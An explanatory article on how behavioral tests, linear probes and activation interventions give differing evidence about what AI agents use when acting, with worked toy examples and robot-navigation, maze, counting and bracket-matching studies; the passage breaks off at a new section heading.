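# When behavioral and internal causal evidence about an agent disagree

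## Behavioral tests, probes and interventions on activations

Researchers study an artificial agent's decisions both by changing its situation and recording what it does, and by reading and editing the numbers its neural network computes on the way to an action. The behavioral and internal evidence can seem to disagree. In *Knocked Off Course*, Zlotnikov, Alali and Ben-Shahar (2026) examined simulated robots that follow a person and can be bumped off their heading. With a simple statistical model, they could determine from the network's internal numbers which way a bump had turned the robot, but the part of those numbers that encoded the direction accounted for only a few percent of the rotation's effect on the robot's next turn. Whether two such findings contradict each other depends on what each method measures.

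### How a policy network chooses an action

A policy is the function that turns an agent's observations into actions, or the neural network that computes that function. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a simple example. At each step, the network receives a 64-by-64-pixel color picture of a maze and selects one of five actions: up, down, left, right or stay put. A piece of cheese marks the goal.

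The maze network has 15 convolutional layers between the picture it receives and the action it outputs. Each layer combines the numbers it receives, using weights that stay fixed after training, and passes on the results, which are called activations. The activations change with each new picture. About halfway through the network there are 32,768 of them, arranged in 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze.

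A component is any part of the network that a researcher treats as a unit, such as a single activation, a channel or a whole layer. Most language models and many recent robot policies are transformers, in which the usual components are attention heads and multilayer perceptrons. Attention heads move information between positions in the input, while multilayer perceptrons process each position separately. Each component adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, from which the network computes its final scores.

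The last layer of the maze network produces one score per action. A function called softmax converts the scores to probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Scores of 2 for up, 1 for right and 0 for each of the other three actions give probabilities of about 56%, 21% and 8% each. The agent then either draws an action at random with those probabilities or takes the one with the highest score. If it takes the highest-scoring action, an edit can change the scores a lot without changing the action, so it matters whether an experiment reports scores, probabilities or actions. Some robot policies don't score a fixed set of actions and instead output a short path to drive along. Others keep an internal memory between steps, so their actions depend on earlier observations as well as the current one.

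### Changing the situation

A behavioral counterfactual is a test that changes one thing in the agent's situation and records whether the action changes. With the maze agent, a researcher moves the cheese to another square, keeps the walls and starting point the same, and compares the agent's paths before and after the move. The comparison is informative because training always put the cheese near the top right corner. An agent that had learned only to go to that corner would look competent in every training maze, but would ignore the cheese if it were elsewhere.

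Merely watching an agent does not settle such questions. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) put two agents in a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at the end of one arm. Agent A had trained only in mazes where the floor indicated the pill's position, sand for left and grass for right. Agent B had trained on all four combinations of floor and position. When the floor matched the pill's position as it had in agent A's training, both agents went left for a pill on the left with probability 0.996. The researchers then randomized the pill's position independently of the floor. Agent B's probability of going left for a pill on the left stayed at 0.996, but agent A's fell to 0.536 because it was following the floor, which now matched the pill only half the time. When the researchers varied the floor instead, it determined agent A's choice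 in about 99% of runs and had almost no effect on agent B's.

The standard notation for this distinction comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. P(left | pill left) is the probability that the agent goes left in mazes where the pill is on the left, along with whatever else usually accompanies it there. P(left | do(pill left)) is the probability that the agent goes left when someone has put the pill there, so its position no longer depends on anything else. For agent A, the first probability is 0.996 and the second is 0.536.

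Behavioral tests can also help answer questions about an agent's internal memory. In another of the DeepMind group's mazes, a cue at the start of a wide corridor showed which arm held the reward. Two agents solved the task almost every time, though only one had a memory layer. The researchers suspected that the agent without one kept to one wall of the corridor after seeing the cue and used its position as a substitute for memory. They pushed each agent to the opposite wall halfway along. The agent with memory still reached the correct end with probability 0.996, but for the agent without it, the probability fell to 0.107 with one cue and 0.004 with the other.

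A behavioral counterfactual measures whether the action depends on a variable through all the policy's internal routes combined. It does not locate that dependence within the network. It also covers only the situations tested. For example, an agent that Déletang and colleagues trained with rewards in the southern quarter of a room collected 98.6% of rewards there but 23% of those in the north.

### Reading activations with a probe

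Internal evidence is either observational or causal, and writers often conflate the two. To gather observational evidence, researchers look for statistical relations between a network's activations and some variable of interest, without altering the network.

The usual tool is a probe, a simple model that predicts the variable from the activations. A researcher runs the agent on many inputs, stores the activations at some layer, labels each case with the true value of the variable, and fits the probe to part of the data. A linear probe for a yes-or-no variable computes w·h + b, where h is the list of activations, w is a list of fitted weights and b is a constant, and predicts yes if the result is above zero. If the probe predicts well on cases outside the fitting data, the variable is decodable at that layer. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports that linear probes on two robot policies,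 π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, identified which object the robot should fetch from the activations at the words of the instruction, with essentially perfect accuracy on test data.

A probe can score well by detecting something other than its intended target. For example, when a robot is already steering left, its activations reflect the steering command, so a probe for which way the robot has rotated might succeed by detecting the command. Zlotnikov and colleagues guarded against this by testing on rotations that followed no turn command, in scenes absent from the fitting data.

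Even a probe without that fault provides only correlational evidence, as watching agent A in the T-maze does. It shows that the activations and the variable go together. The weights w belong to the researcher's model, not to the agent's network, and fitting them does not test whether any later layer computes a similar sum. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, therefore classes probing as correlational unless an intervention accompanies it. Visual inspection, which Mini and colleagues first used to pick out 11 of the 128 channels as tracking the position of the cheese, is also correlational. Saying that an agent uses a variable is a stronger claim, because it means that the variable's representation inside the intact agent affects the agent's actions.

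### Editing activations

Testing that claim inside the network requires an intervention. The researcher runs the network on an observation, overwrites some activations partway through, lets the remaining layers compute as usual, and compares the output with that of an unedited run. Since the two runs differ only in the edit, the edit caused any difference in output. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) points out that networks are unusually good subjects for causal analysis, because the experimenter knows every connection, can set any variable and can read all of them at once. The hard part is working out what the variables represent.

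Ablation removes a component's contribution, but something has to replace it because a transformer has no null value for a component's output (*Through the Looking Glass*, 2026). Three replacements are common, and the 11 cheese-tracking channels can illustrate each.

- Zero ablation sets the activations to 0. In the maze: blank the 11 channels and see whether the agent still heads for the cheese.
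- Mean ablation substitutes an average over many inputs. In the maze: give each channel its average over thousands of mazes, so that no one cheese position stands out.
- Resample ablation substitutes the values from a different input. In the maze: fill the channels with what they contained in some other maze, drawn at random.

Setting an activation to zero is the simplest form of ablation, but the hardest to justify. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), zero is an arbitrary value to the network, and there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state. If a channel normally sits near 3 whether or not there is cheese in view, setting it to 0 gives the later layers an input they never received in training, and the agent may fail for that reason alone. Mean and resample ablation usually stay closer to normal activations, but they remove less. They delete what varies across the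 chosen inputs and keep what is constant, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, so their effect depends on which inputs are chosen. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computed its mean ablations over 20,000 samples, separately for each position in the text.

Researchers test whether a component is necessary by removing it, or "ablating" it, and whether it is sufficient by ablating everything else. Barez and colleagues define a component's necessity score as 1 minus the ratio of performance after the ablation to performance before. If an agent reaches the cheese in 80 of 100 mazes when intact and in 20 after the ablation, the component's score is 1 − 20/80 = 0.75. They recommend ablating random components of the same total size for comparison, since almost any damage might lower performance somewhat.

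The choice of replacement value matters more in some tests than in others. In the language-model experiments of *Through the Looking Glass*, results with the three replacements differed by at most seven percentage points when the researchers removed the components they had identified as necessary. When they kept only those components and replaced the rest, the model kept its prediction in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with resampled values. The figure was higher with zeros because zeroing the rest also removed parts of the network that suppress the prediction, not because of the components that remained.

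Activation patching, or an interchange intervention, copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. It works like resample ablation, except that the researcher chooses a source input that differs in a known respect and predicts how the output should change. Mini and colleagues copied the activations of the 11 channels from a source maze into another maze and checked the agent's most probable action at the fork where the routes to the cheese and the top right corner separate. Across 200 mazes, that action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the source maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The difference is evidence that the channels affect the agent's choice through the cheese's position, though the 11% suggests that they also carry a little other information.

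Steering adds a vector v to the activations h to push behavior in a chosen direction, replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the vector's strength. The maze researchers computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector during a run made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it did not similarly increase that likelihood. A successful steering edit shows that later layers respond to the vector at the strength the researcher chose, but not whether the unmodified network ever produces it at that strength.

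### Total and direct effects

An edit to one component usually changes the ones after it, so there are two answers to how much the edit mattered. Let u be the observation, Z the component, z′ its replacement value, Y the output score, and M all the other components, with m(u) their original values. Following McGrath and colleagues, and writing Y(u) for the score in the unedited run:

Total effect = Y(u | do(Z = z′)) − Y(u)

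Direct effect = Y(u | do(Z = z′, M = m(u))) − Y(u)

The total effect of an edit includes the changes it causes through downstream components. The experimenter isolates the direct effect by holding all other components at the values they had before the edit.

Suppose a maze agent at a fork scores "left" as the sum of two components, A + B, and scores "right" as a constant 1. On this observation, A outputs 4. B comes later and outputs half of A's value, which is 2, so the score for left is 6 and the agent goes left. Zero-ablating A while holding B at 2 lowers the score for left to 2, a direct effect of −4, and the agent still goes left. If B recomputes, it also drops to 0. The score for left is then 0, a total effect of −6, and the agent goes right. Restoring A to 4 while leaving B at 0 isolates the remaining −2, which is the indirect effect. If B instead rose when A fell, the total effect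 would be smaller in size than the direct effect.

Plain ablation and patching measure total effects. In a transformer, a researcher can estimate a component's direct effect on the output scores more simply, by passing only that component's output through the network's last scoring step. This works because the final scores are nearly a sum of the components' contributions.

### Positive controls

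When an edit leaves the action unchanged, the component may be irrelevant to the action, or the test may have been unable to show an effect. A positive control, which is an edit known to change the output, helps distinguish these cases when run with the same procedure and measure. In the maze network, copying all 32,768 activations of the middle layer from another maze must reproduce that maze's action scores, because the later layers receive no other input. If it doesn't, the experiment is faulty. Zlotnikov and colleagues copied the robot's whole internal state at the point of decision, which reproduced 73 to 100% of the effect of reversing the rotation in one of their three sets of scenes. They also patched random directions of matched size to measure how much an arbitrary edit affects the robot's behavior.

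## When two findings about an agent conflict

*Encoded but Not in Control* tests four robot policies whose training had paired a scene with one object. When asked for a different object in plain view, the robots still went toward the usual object in 86.5 to 98.3% of simulated attempts, depending on the policy, and toward the requested object in only 0.5 to 13%. Yet linear probes on two of the policies could identify the requested object almost perfectly.

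These results seem to contradict each other, but both are true, and two true statements cannot be inconsistent. The conflict comes from a third statement that people rarely write down, which is that a policy acts on whatever a probe can decode from it. Such a premise is a bridging assumption. Written out in full, the argument has this form:

- Finding: a probe can decode the requested object from the policy's activations.
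- Finding: changing the requested object rarely changes which object the robot goes for.
- Bridging assumption: a policy acts on any variable that a probe can decode from its activations.

The two findings and the bridging assumption cannot all be true, so at least one is false. Sometimes a finding is false. Suppose a researcher copied the whole middle layer of the maze network from one maze into another and the action scores did not change to match. The experiment must be faulty, because the later layers receive no other input and so must depend on the middle layer. Most bridging assumptions are not guaranteed in this way. If both findings survive scrutiny, the assumption is false for that agent.

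Neuroscientists have argued over the same inference, which Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) named the "decoder's dictum" in *Decoding the Brain*. According to this dictum, if a classifier can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, that is strong evidence that the pattern represents the information. They define a representation as something that plays a role in the system because of the information it carries, so the dictum is partly a claim that the system uses the information. They reconstruct the case for it as follows. If a classifier can tell two patterns apart, the patterns contain information about what distinguishes them. If neurons represent something through their joint activity, some procedure must be able to decode it. Representing something means carrying information about it in a form that the rest of the brain can use. Finally, a linear classifier combines its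 inputs much as a downstream neuron does, so the brain can read whatever the classifier can.

Ritchie and colleagues reject the comparison between classifiers and neurons because a linear classifier will exploit any difference between conditions, whether or not anything in the brain responds to it. In their example from brain scans, a classifier identified visual motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex and 65% from an area called V5/MT+. However, most cells in V5/MT+ encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion at all. These findings conflict only if we assume that the area where motion is easiest to decode is the one that represents it. The classifier probably did better with early visual areas because they respond slightly more strongly to some directions than others, a bias that V5/MT+ lacks.

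In research on artificial agents, five bridging assumptions fail in practice:

1. The agent uses whatever a probe can decode.
2. Editing activations along a probe's direction changes the variable as the agent represents it.
3. Removing a component that matters changes behavior.
4. What an edit can make the agent do is what the intact agent does.
5. A mechanism that finds the answer determines the action.

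Each of these holds for some networks, so it is easy to rely on them without noticing. For example, Othello-GPT, a transformer trained to predict the next move in games of Othello, uses information that probes can decode. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) recounts that probes recovered the board state from its activations with few errors, and that intervening on this information changed its predicted moves in line with the rules of the game.

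### A toy agent that breaks the assumptions

An agent small enough to work through by hand can show how the assumptions fail. The agent stands at a fork in a maze, with cheese at the end of one arm. Let c be 1 if the cheese is on the left and 0 if it is on the right. Its network has three units that each copy c, so h1 = h2 = h3 = c. The agent goes left if h1 + h2 is at least 1, and otherwise goes right.

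| Test | Cheese | h1 + h2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | left | 2 | Agent goes left |
| Move the cheese to the right | right | 0 | Agent goes right: action flips |
| Train a probe on h3 | either side | 2 or 0 | Probe predicts c with 100% accuracy |
| Set h3 to 0 | left | 2 | Agent goes left: no effect |
| Set h1 to 0 | left | 1 | Agent goes left: no effect |
| Set h1 and h2 to 0 | left | 0 | Agent goes right: action flips |
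| Set h1 to 1 | right | 1 | Agent goes left: action flips |

In this agent, each unit's value is 0 when the cheese is on the right. Zeroing a unit therefore has the same effect as patching in its value from a maze with the cheese on the right.

The probe reads the cheese's position perfectly from h3, but h3 has no effect on the action because the rule for choosing an action does not include it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes the general case, in which the activations have two parts. One part contains a readable variable, and the rest of the network takes its input only from the other. Watching more runs would not expose the problem, because h3 matches the action in every unedited run and so predicts it as well as h1 and h2 do. The match fails only in states that the intact agent never produces, such as h = (1, 1, 0). The paper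 therefore suggests testing how a variable relates to the output on activations beyond those that real inputs generate.

Editing along a probe's direction can fail even when the agent does use the variable. Because the three units always agree, many different probes are equally accurate. Suppose a probe computes w1h1 + w2h2 + w3h3. The weights (0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) all give exactly c. Now put the cheese on the left, so that h = (1, 1, 1), and shift the activations along each probe's weights until that probe reads 0:

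- With weights (0, 0, 1), the activations become (1, 1, 0) and the agent still goes left.
- With weights (1, 0, 0), they become (0, 1, 1) and the agent still goes left.
- With weights (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), they become (0, 0, 0) and the agent goes right.

Each of the three edits prevents its probe from detecting the cheese's position, but only one also prevents the agent from using it. The data from unedited runs give no reason to favor that edit's probe over the others.

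Something similar happens in large networks. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranks a language model's features twice, by how much weight a probe gives them and by how sensitive the model's choice between "true" and "false" is to them. Many of the features with high probe weights were not the ones driving the output. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), probes gave informative readings in both Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. Editing a single direction worked in Chameleon-7B, but even editing 16 directions had no selective effect in BAGEL. The researcher may also have mislabeled the feature. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* notes that Othello-GPT's activations often fit "mine" and "theirs" more naturally than "black" and "white". A black piece is "mine" on black's turn and "theirs" on white's, so an edit meant to turn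 a square black could have opposite meanings on alternate moves.

Ablating the toy agent's units one at a time would suggest that none of them matters. When the cheese is on the left, either h1 or h2 can reach the threshold alone, so zeroing just one of them doesn't change the agent's turn. But the agent does depend on the cheese's position, and zeroing both units makes it turn the wrong way. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, found a less tidy example in a small network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. Silencing neuron 0 alone hardly affected the score, but when they silenced units in many combinations, neuron 0 ranked as the most influential. Cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other single connection. Apparently the network played better without neuron 0 than with neuron 0 missing this connection.

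In the last row of the table, the cheese is on the right and setting h1 to 1 sends the agent left. The intact agent never goes left when the cheese is on the right, and its h1 is never 1 while h2 is 0. The edit therefore shows how the decision rule responds to an unusual state, not how the agent ordinarily behaves. Experimenters still need unusual states, because only these can separate h3 from the units that the agent uses. Experiments on such states can establish what the action depends on, but finding out whether the agent ever reaches them requires evidence from unedited runs.

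The toy agent always acts on the cheese's position, but adding one more unit, r, shows how a mechanism can compute the answer without determining the action. Let r = 1 in mazes where training always put the cheese on the right, and r = 0 elsewhere, and let the agent go left only if h1 + h2 − 3r is at least 1. When the cheese is moved to the left in a familiar maze, the total is 2 − 3 = −1, and the agent goes right. Unlike h3, h1 and h2 contribute to this decision, but they only raise the total from −3 to −1, which isn't enough to change the action.

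The robot policies may work in a similar way. *Encoded but Not in Control* applied each policy's final action readout to its intermediate layers to see what movement those layers would produce if processing stopped there. Asking for a different object in the scene changed these intermediate predictions, and replacing the instruction with a random sentence generally changed them more. The instruction therefore had some influence on how the policy computed the action, even though the robot usually went for the old object. The readout does not show what outweighed the instruction, because the intermediate predictions are not calibrated forecasts of the robot's movements.

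### Association, intervention and counterfactual claims

Many bridging assumptions take a result of one type and treat it as support for a claim of a stronger type. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal claims about language models, sort such claims with a hierarchy that comes from Judea Pearl:

- Association: does A go together with B?
- Intervention: does changing A change B?
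- Counterfactual: in this particular case, would changing A have changed B?

Each level of claim needs stronger evidence than the one before. The main example is a language model's refusal to answer harmful requests. If activations at some layer predict refusal, then refusal can be decoded from that layer, but the layer may not produce it. If overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal under the conditions tested, but other mechanisms may also produce it. A counterfactual claim is that a specific change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular harmful prompt that it answered. Even if that claim is correct, it may not hold for other prompts.

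Applied to the toy agent, the hierarchy gives the following:

| Test | Level | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the cheese | Intervention | The action depends on the cheese's position | The dependence runs through a particular unit |
| Probe h3 | Association | h3 carries the cheese's position | The agent uses h3 |
| Set h3 to 0 | Intervention | The agent can go left without h3 | The agent does not use the cheese's position |
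| Set h1 to 0 | Intervention | The agent can go left without h1 if h2 is intact | The agent does not use h1 |
| Set h1 and h2 to 0 | Intervention | To go left, the agent needs at least one of h1 and h2 | The agent needs both |
| Set h1 to 1 | Intervention | h1 is enough to send the agent left | h1 acts alone in the intact agent |

Moving the cheese counts as an intervention, although such tests are usually called behavioral counterfactuals. Joshi and colleagues class both changes to the input and changes to activations as interventions, and reserve "counterfactual" for claims about what would have happened in a specific run.

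The two rows about h1 illustrate the difference between sufficiency and necessity. Setting h1 to 1 is sufficient to send the agent left, but h1 is not necessary, since h2 can do the same. Steering may similarly work through a shortcut that the model does not normally take.

Joshi and colleagues think counterfactual claims mostly can't be verified without controlled supervision. Pearl's procedure for evaluating these claims has three steps: infer the unobserved conditions behind the original run, make the change, and compute the result while holding those conditions fixed. They argue that standard activation patching carries out only the second step.

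This caution seems too strong for the toy agent. Its rule is fully known and deterministic, so there are no unobserved conditions to infer. If the agent went left in one run, we can work out that it would have gone right had h1 and h2 both been 0. The five interventions in the table therefore also support counterfactual claims about the runs in which they were made. The same reasoning applies to a single pass through a real network. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) explains that a given input and edit allow only one set of activations and one output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) likewise describes a network as a causal model that contains the answers to interventional and counterfactual questions about its components.

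When an agent's choices are partly random, it is harder to tell whether an edit would have changed a particular run. Suppose an agent goes left with probability 0.7, and an edit lowers this to 0.4. The edit clearly affects the probability, but whether it changes a given run depends on the random draw. If the program draws a number between 0 and 1 and goes left when it is below the probability, a run with a draw of 0.3 goes left with or without the edit, while a run with a draw of 0.5 switches to the right. The edit would have changed three in seven of the runs that originally went left, but an experimenter can identify which ones only if the draws were saved.

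A robot's surroundings also have to stay the same, because each action affects what the camera sees next. Zlotnikov and colleagues kept them the same by replaying recorded trajectories. To measure how much the direction of a bump mattered at a given moment, they rendered the event again with the rotation reversed and every pixel in the earlier frames unchanged.

The caution matters more when a claim is about a concept rather than a specific set of numbers. An experimenter can compute what a robot would have done if certain activations had been different. To say what it would have done if it had not registered the bump, the experimenter also has to know which activations constitute registering it. That again depends on the assumption that an edit along a probe's direction changes the variable as the agent represents it.

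Published papers often blur these levels. Joshi and colleagues used language models, with some human checking, to compare the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of the claims, the wording could suggest a higher level than the method supported. Most often, the researchers had patched activations and then called what they found "the circuit" for a behavior, as if there could be no other. In 12.4% of claims the gap was two levels, as when a paper describes a probe result as what a model "encodes". The overall figure falls to 47% if claims whose only problem is such a conventional phrase are counted as harmless. It measures how claims are worded, not whether the findings are wrong. But someone who reads that a policy "encodes" its instructions will probably expect the robot to follow them.

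## Variables that can be decoded but are not used

Training rewards a network for its outputs. It does little to remove information that the outputs don't need, so activations can carry variables that don't affect what the agent does. A probe may predict such a variable as accurately as one that the agent uses.

### Why a probe can succeed on an unused variable

Sometimes a network carries a variable forward from its input and then makes no use of it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Their network receives three whole numbers from 0 to 9, called i, j and k, and outputs their sum. Its middle layer has three units:

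- h1 = i + j
- h2 = i + j + k
- h3 = k

The output is 0·h1 + 1·h2 + 0·h3. A probe can read i + j from h1 without error, but h1 has an output weight of zero. For the input (1, 2, 3), the units are (3, 6, 3) and the output is 6. If we replace h1 with 9, its value from a run on (4, 5, 6), the output stays at 6. It would change to 9 + 3 = 12 if the network added i and j first and then added k to h1.

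A variable can also be decodable because it correlates with something the agent does use. In agent A's training T-mazes, for example, a probe for the pill's position could succeed by detecting the type of floor.

Other decodable variables are left over from earlier steps. In a transformer, a component's output stays in the residual stream unless a later component cancels it. After attention copies a result to the token position where later layers use it, the original can remain decodable but have no further effect.

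### What probe controls can rule out

One common control is to shuffle the labels randomly across cases, fit the probe again and test it on new data. This gives the accuracy to expect by chance. For a yes-or-no variable, that accuracy can exceed 50% if one answer is much more common or if the researcher reports only the best of many layers.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced a stricter version that gives each distinct input a random label and keeps that label wherever the input appears. A probe can do well on these labels only by memorizing inputs. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the true labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

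Geiger and colleagues applied this control to BERT, a language model they had trained to judge the logical relation between two sentences. Probes for the relation between single matching words, such as two nouns, were nearly 100% accurate at almost every location, but their selectivity was high only in the last few layers. It was lower in earlier layers because words can be identified so well from them that a probe can memorize pairs of words. Selectivity was near zero for negation and for words like "every" and "some" because there are so few pairs to memorize. Low selectivity therefore doesn't show that the information is missing.

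Another control is to fit the same probe to an untrained network with the same layout but random weights. If the probe does equally well there, training did not create the information. In the arithmetic network, for example, random weights would make each middle unit a random weighted sum of i, j and k. A linear probe can almost always recover all three numbers from three such sums, and therefore i + j.

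Neither control tests whether the network uses the variable. In the arithmetic network, a probe on h1 would be highly selective for i + j, because it could not learn random labels for the pairs (i, j) from their sum alone, yet h1 has no effect on the output. If a probe does better on a trained network than on an untrained one, training has made the variable easier to decode, but this may be because the variable helps with a different output or an earlier step of the computation.

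### Robots bumped off course

Zlotnikov and colleagues combined probes, interventions and behavioral tests on three policies for person-following robots: Uni-NaVid (7 billion parameters), LightNav-0 (4 billion) and OmTrackVLA (0.6 billion). The benchmark has 2,102 episodes in three sets of indoor scenes.

The most damaging disturbance in the benchmark was a bump that instantly turned the robot until the person was out of view. At its most severe, it cut a policy's usual success by 81 to 95%. To find the person again, the robot should turn back the opposite way. With the person out of view, it has to work out that direction from how the view changed. A policy could fail because it never encodes the rotation, because it loses the information on the way, or because the information reaches the point of decision but doesn't affect the decision.

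The researchers applied linear probes to the decision state, the activations at the position from which the network computes its action. They fitted the probes on undisturbed driving and tested them on 1,374 rotations that followed no turn command. The table gives the accuracy at the most informative layer, with a range over the three sets of scenes. The other columns come from separate tests in which the bump hid the person.

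| Policy | Probe accuracy for the rotation's side | First turn was back toward the person | Found the person within 20 steps: policy alone | Found: controller turning by coin flip | Found: controller given the true direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uni-NaVid | 63–74% | 57% | 47–60% | 50–55% | 87–90% |
| LightNav-0 | 92–94% | 64% | 44–53% | 51–54% | 94–97% |
| OmTrackVLA | 27–34% | 57% | 34–40% | 54–65% | 97–98% |

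OmTrackVLA's probe did worse than chance, and reversing its answers would make it right 66 to 73% of the time. The probe was trained on ordinary driving, and Zlotnikov and colleagues think it was detecting the turn that the policy planned in response. To check for leaks, they also probed each decision state one step before the rotation, where accuracy was 42 to 56%.

The last two columns show that the missing turn affected recovery. A scripted controller took over after the bump and turned the robot with the policy's own actions. One version was given the rotation's true direction, and the other chose a direction at random. Both had the same timing and the same limit on turning. Having the true direction raised the share of recoveries by 33 to 45 percentage points. It also raised LightNav-0's success over whole episodes from 21% to 82%, compared with 92% when nothing disturbed the robot.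 The controller got the direction from the simulator, not from the probe. The direction decoded from Uni-NaVid's activations is much less reliable, so a controller that relied on it would recover less often.

To find out whether the decodable direction affected the turn, the researchers copied activations from a mirrored run, in which the rotation went the other way, into the original one. For rotation e, let D_e be the change in the robot's turn when the whole input is mirrored, and let Δ_e be the change when only the copied activations are. The share of the mirror's effect that a patch carries is

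M = Σ sign(D_e) · Δ_e / Σ |D_e|

The sign function makes a patch's effect count as positive only when the patch moves the turn in the same direction as mirroring did. Suppose mirroring changes the turn by 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2 in three cases, and a patch changes it by 0.02, −0.01 and −0.01. The numerator is 0.02 + 0.01 − 0.01 = 0.02 and the denominator is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1, so M is 2%.

The researchers used the whole decision state as the positive control and random directions for comparison. The component along the probe's direction accounted for under 3% of the mirror's effect at every layer, while eight attention heads in late layers accounted for 60% of it in Uni-NaVid and 66% in OmTrackVLA. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction never made the corrective turn more likely, and erasing that direction changed the share of corrective turns by at most one percentage point.

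Mirroring a rotation also moves the person to the other side of the picture, and the policies mostly turn toward the person. A direction that encoded only the rotation could therefore account for a small share of the total effect even if the policies used it. But when the person was out of view, the decoded direction still accounted for at most 5% of the effect at the final layer.

These edits tested only one linear direction, so the policies may still use the rotation in some other form. In the behavioral tests, the first turn after a sudden bump was in the correct direction only slightly more often than chance. After a gradual bump, in which the camera showed the person leaving, LightNav-0 and OmTrackVLA turned in the correct direction in 80% and 76% of cases, and Uni-NaVid in 56%. With the person out of view, Uni-NaVid tended to turn in the same direction as the rotation, so the rotation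 had some influence on its turn but made it worse.

The researchers then fine-tuned Uni-NaVid into four versions, using a small dataset that included rotations and equaled 1.7% of its original training data. Success rates from the same state at the moment of loss rose by 5 to 8 percentage points after a sudden bump and by 12 to 22 after a gradual one. Two versions output statements of how the robot has moved and where the person is before choosing an action. When the researchers swapped "left" and "right" in those statements, the first turn reversed in 68 to 84% of cases.

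With the person out of view, the fine-tuned versions nearly always tended to turn against the rotation. But in all four, the direction the probe decodes carried under 1% of the mirror's effect. The policy had learned to use the rotation by another route. A negligible share is therefore strong evidence that the policy makes little use of the decoded direction, but it can't show on its own that the policy ignores the rotation.

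*Act on What You See* (2026) describes a related case with less evidence. Zlotnikov and colleagues studied a navigation policy whose activations encode whether a collision is imminent and whether an obstacle is a person. They report that the policy's avoidance follows neither variable, but they did not edit the activations. The results show that the policy fails to act on available information as one would want. They do not show where the information stops having an effect, or whether it affects other aspects of the robot's movement.

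### Counting objects

Within one network, the mismatch between what can be decoded and what is used can occur in both directions. For *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes in an image. It did so with 100% accuracy. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and keeps a set of activations, called a token, for each patch. An extra token, the CLS token, gathers information from the whole image, and the network normally computes its answer from that token alone.

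The researchers took an image with two objects, A and B, and made a copy without B. They copied the activations for object A from one run into the other. Although A looks the same in both images, copying its middle-layer activations from the two-object run changed the answer for the one-object image from 1 to 2, and the reverse edit changed 2 to 1. Linear probes could read the total count from these activations only weakly. In the final layers, the probes exceeded 90% accuracy, but copying the activations no longer changed the answer.

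This is probably because attention moves information about the count from the object tokens to the CLS token. During this transfer, changing an object token can still affect the answer. Afterwards, the object tokens still hold an accurate count, but the model no longer uses it.

The middle-layer result suggests that a probe should not be used to rule variables out, because a token may influence the count without containing the total in a form that a linear probe can read. Tests with more objects support this. When the correct count was 3 and the altered image showed only a rectangle, copying in the rectangle's token raised the answer to 2 but never to 3. The probe scores may also be weak partly because the training set had 750 images, which is few for tokens with 768 activations each.

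Probes could also read the count from the CLS token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying the token's activation changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention was still updating the token in the middle layers, so later layers could change the copied activation.

### Matching brackets

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) used a task for which they knew every relevant variable. They trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on nested sequences of brackets such as ([{}]). To predict a closing bracket, the network must identify the most recent bracket that is still open. Other variables also describe the nesting, such as its depth (the number of brackets currently open) and the distance between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms.

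In the basic model, the probes' estimates correlated with the true values at 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance. The researchers removed the directions these probes had found and measured accuracy on brackets that closed at least ten positions after they opened. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. They also blocked attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket.

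| Edit | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Remove 2 directions that encode distance | 0 |
| Remove 2 random directions | −20 |
| Remove 8 directions that encode distance | −1.5 |
| Remove 8 random directions | −49 |
| Block attention to the matching bracket | −97 |
| Block attention to a random position | −1.4 |

The last two rows come from harder versions of the task, with more bracket types or deeper nesting. In those versions, removing the direction that encodes depth also had no effect.

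Most experiments use random directions to show that an effect is larger than arbitrary damage would produce. Here, they show that the test could detect damage and that the distance directions mattered less than random ones.

The network may still use depth or distance. Attention compares a query from one position with keys from the others. When Sharma and colleagues removed the directions found by the probes from the queries and keys, the share of attention going to the correct bracket fell by between 0.78 and 0.89. They conclude that these directions help direct attention.

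The two results may be compatible because the probes read the output of the last block, after attention has already found the matching bracket. An edit there would come too late to disturb the search. But the researchers report no random comparison for the queries and keys, so it is unclear how much of the drop is specific to depth and distance. The safest conclusion is that predicting from the last block's output does not require these directions.

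### Features behind a truth probe

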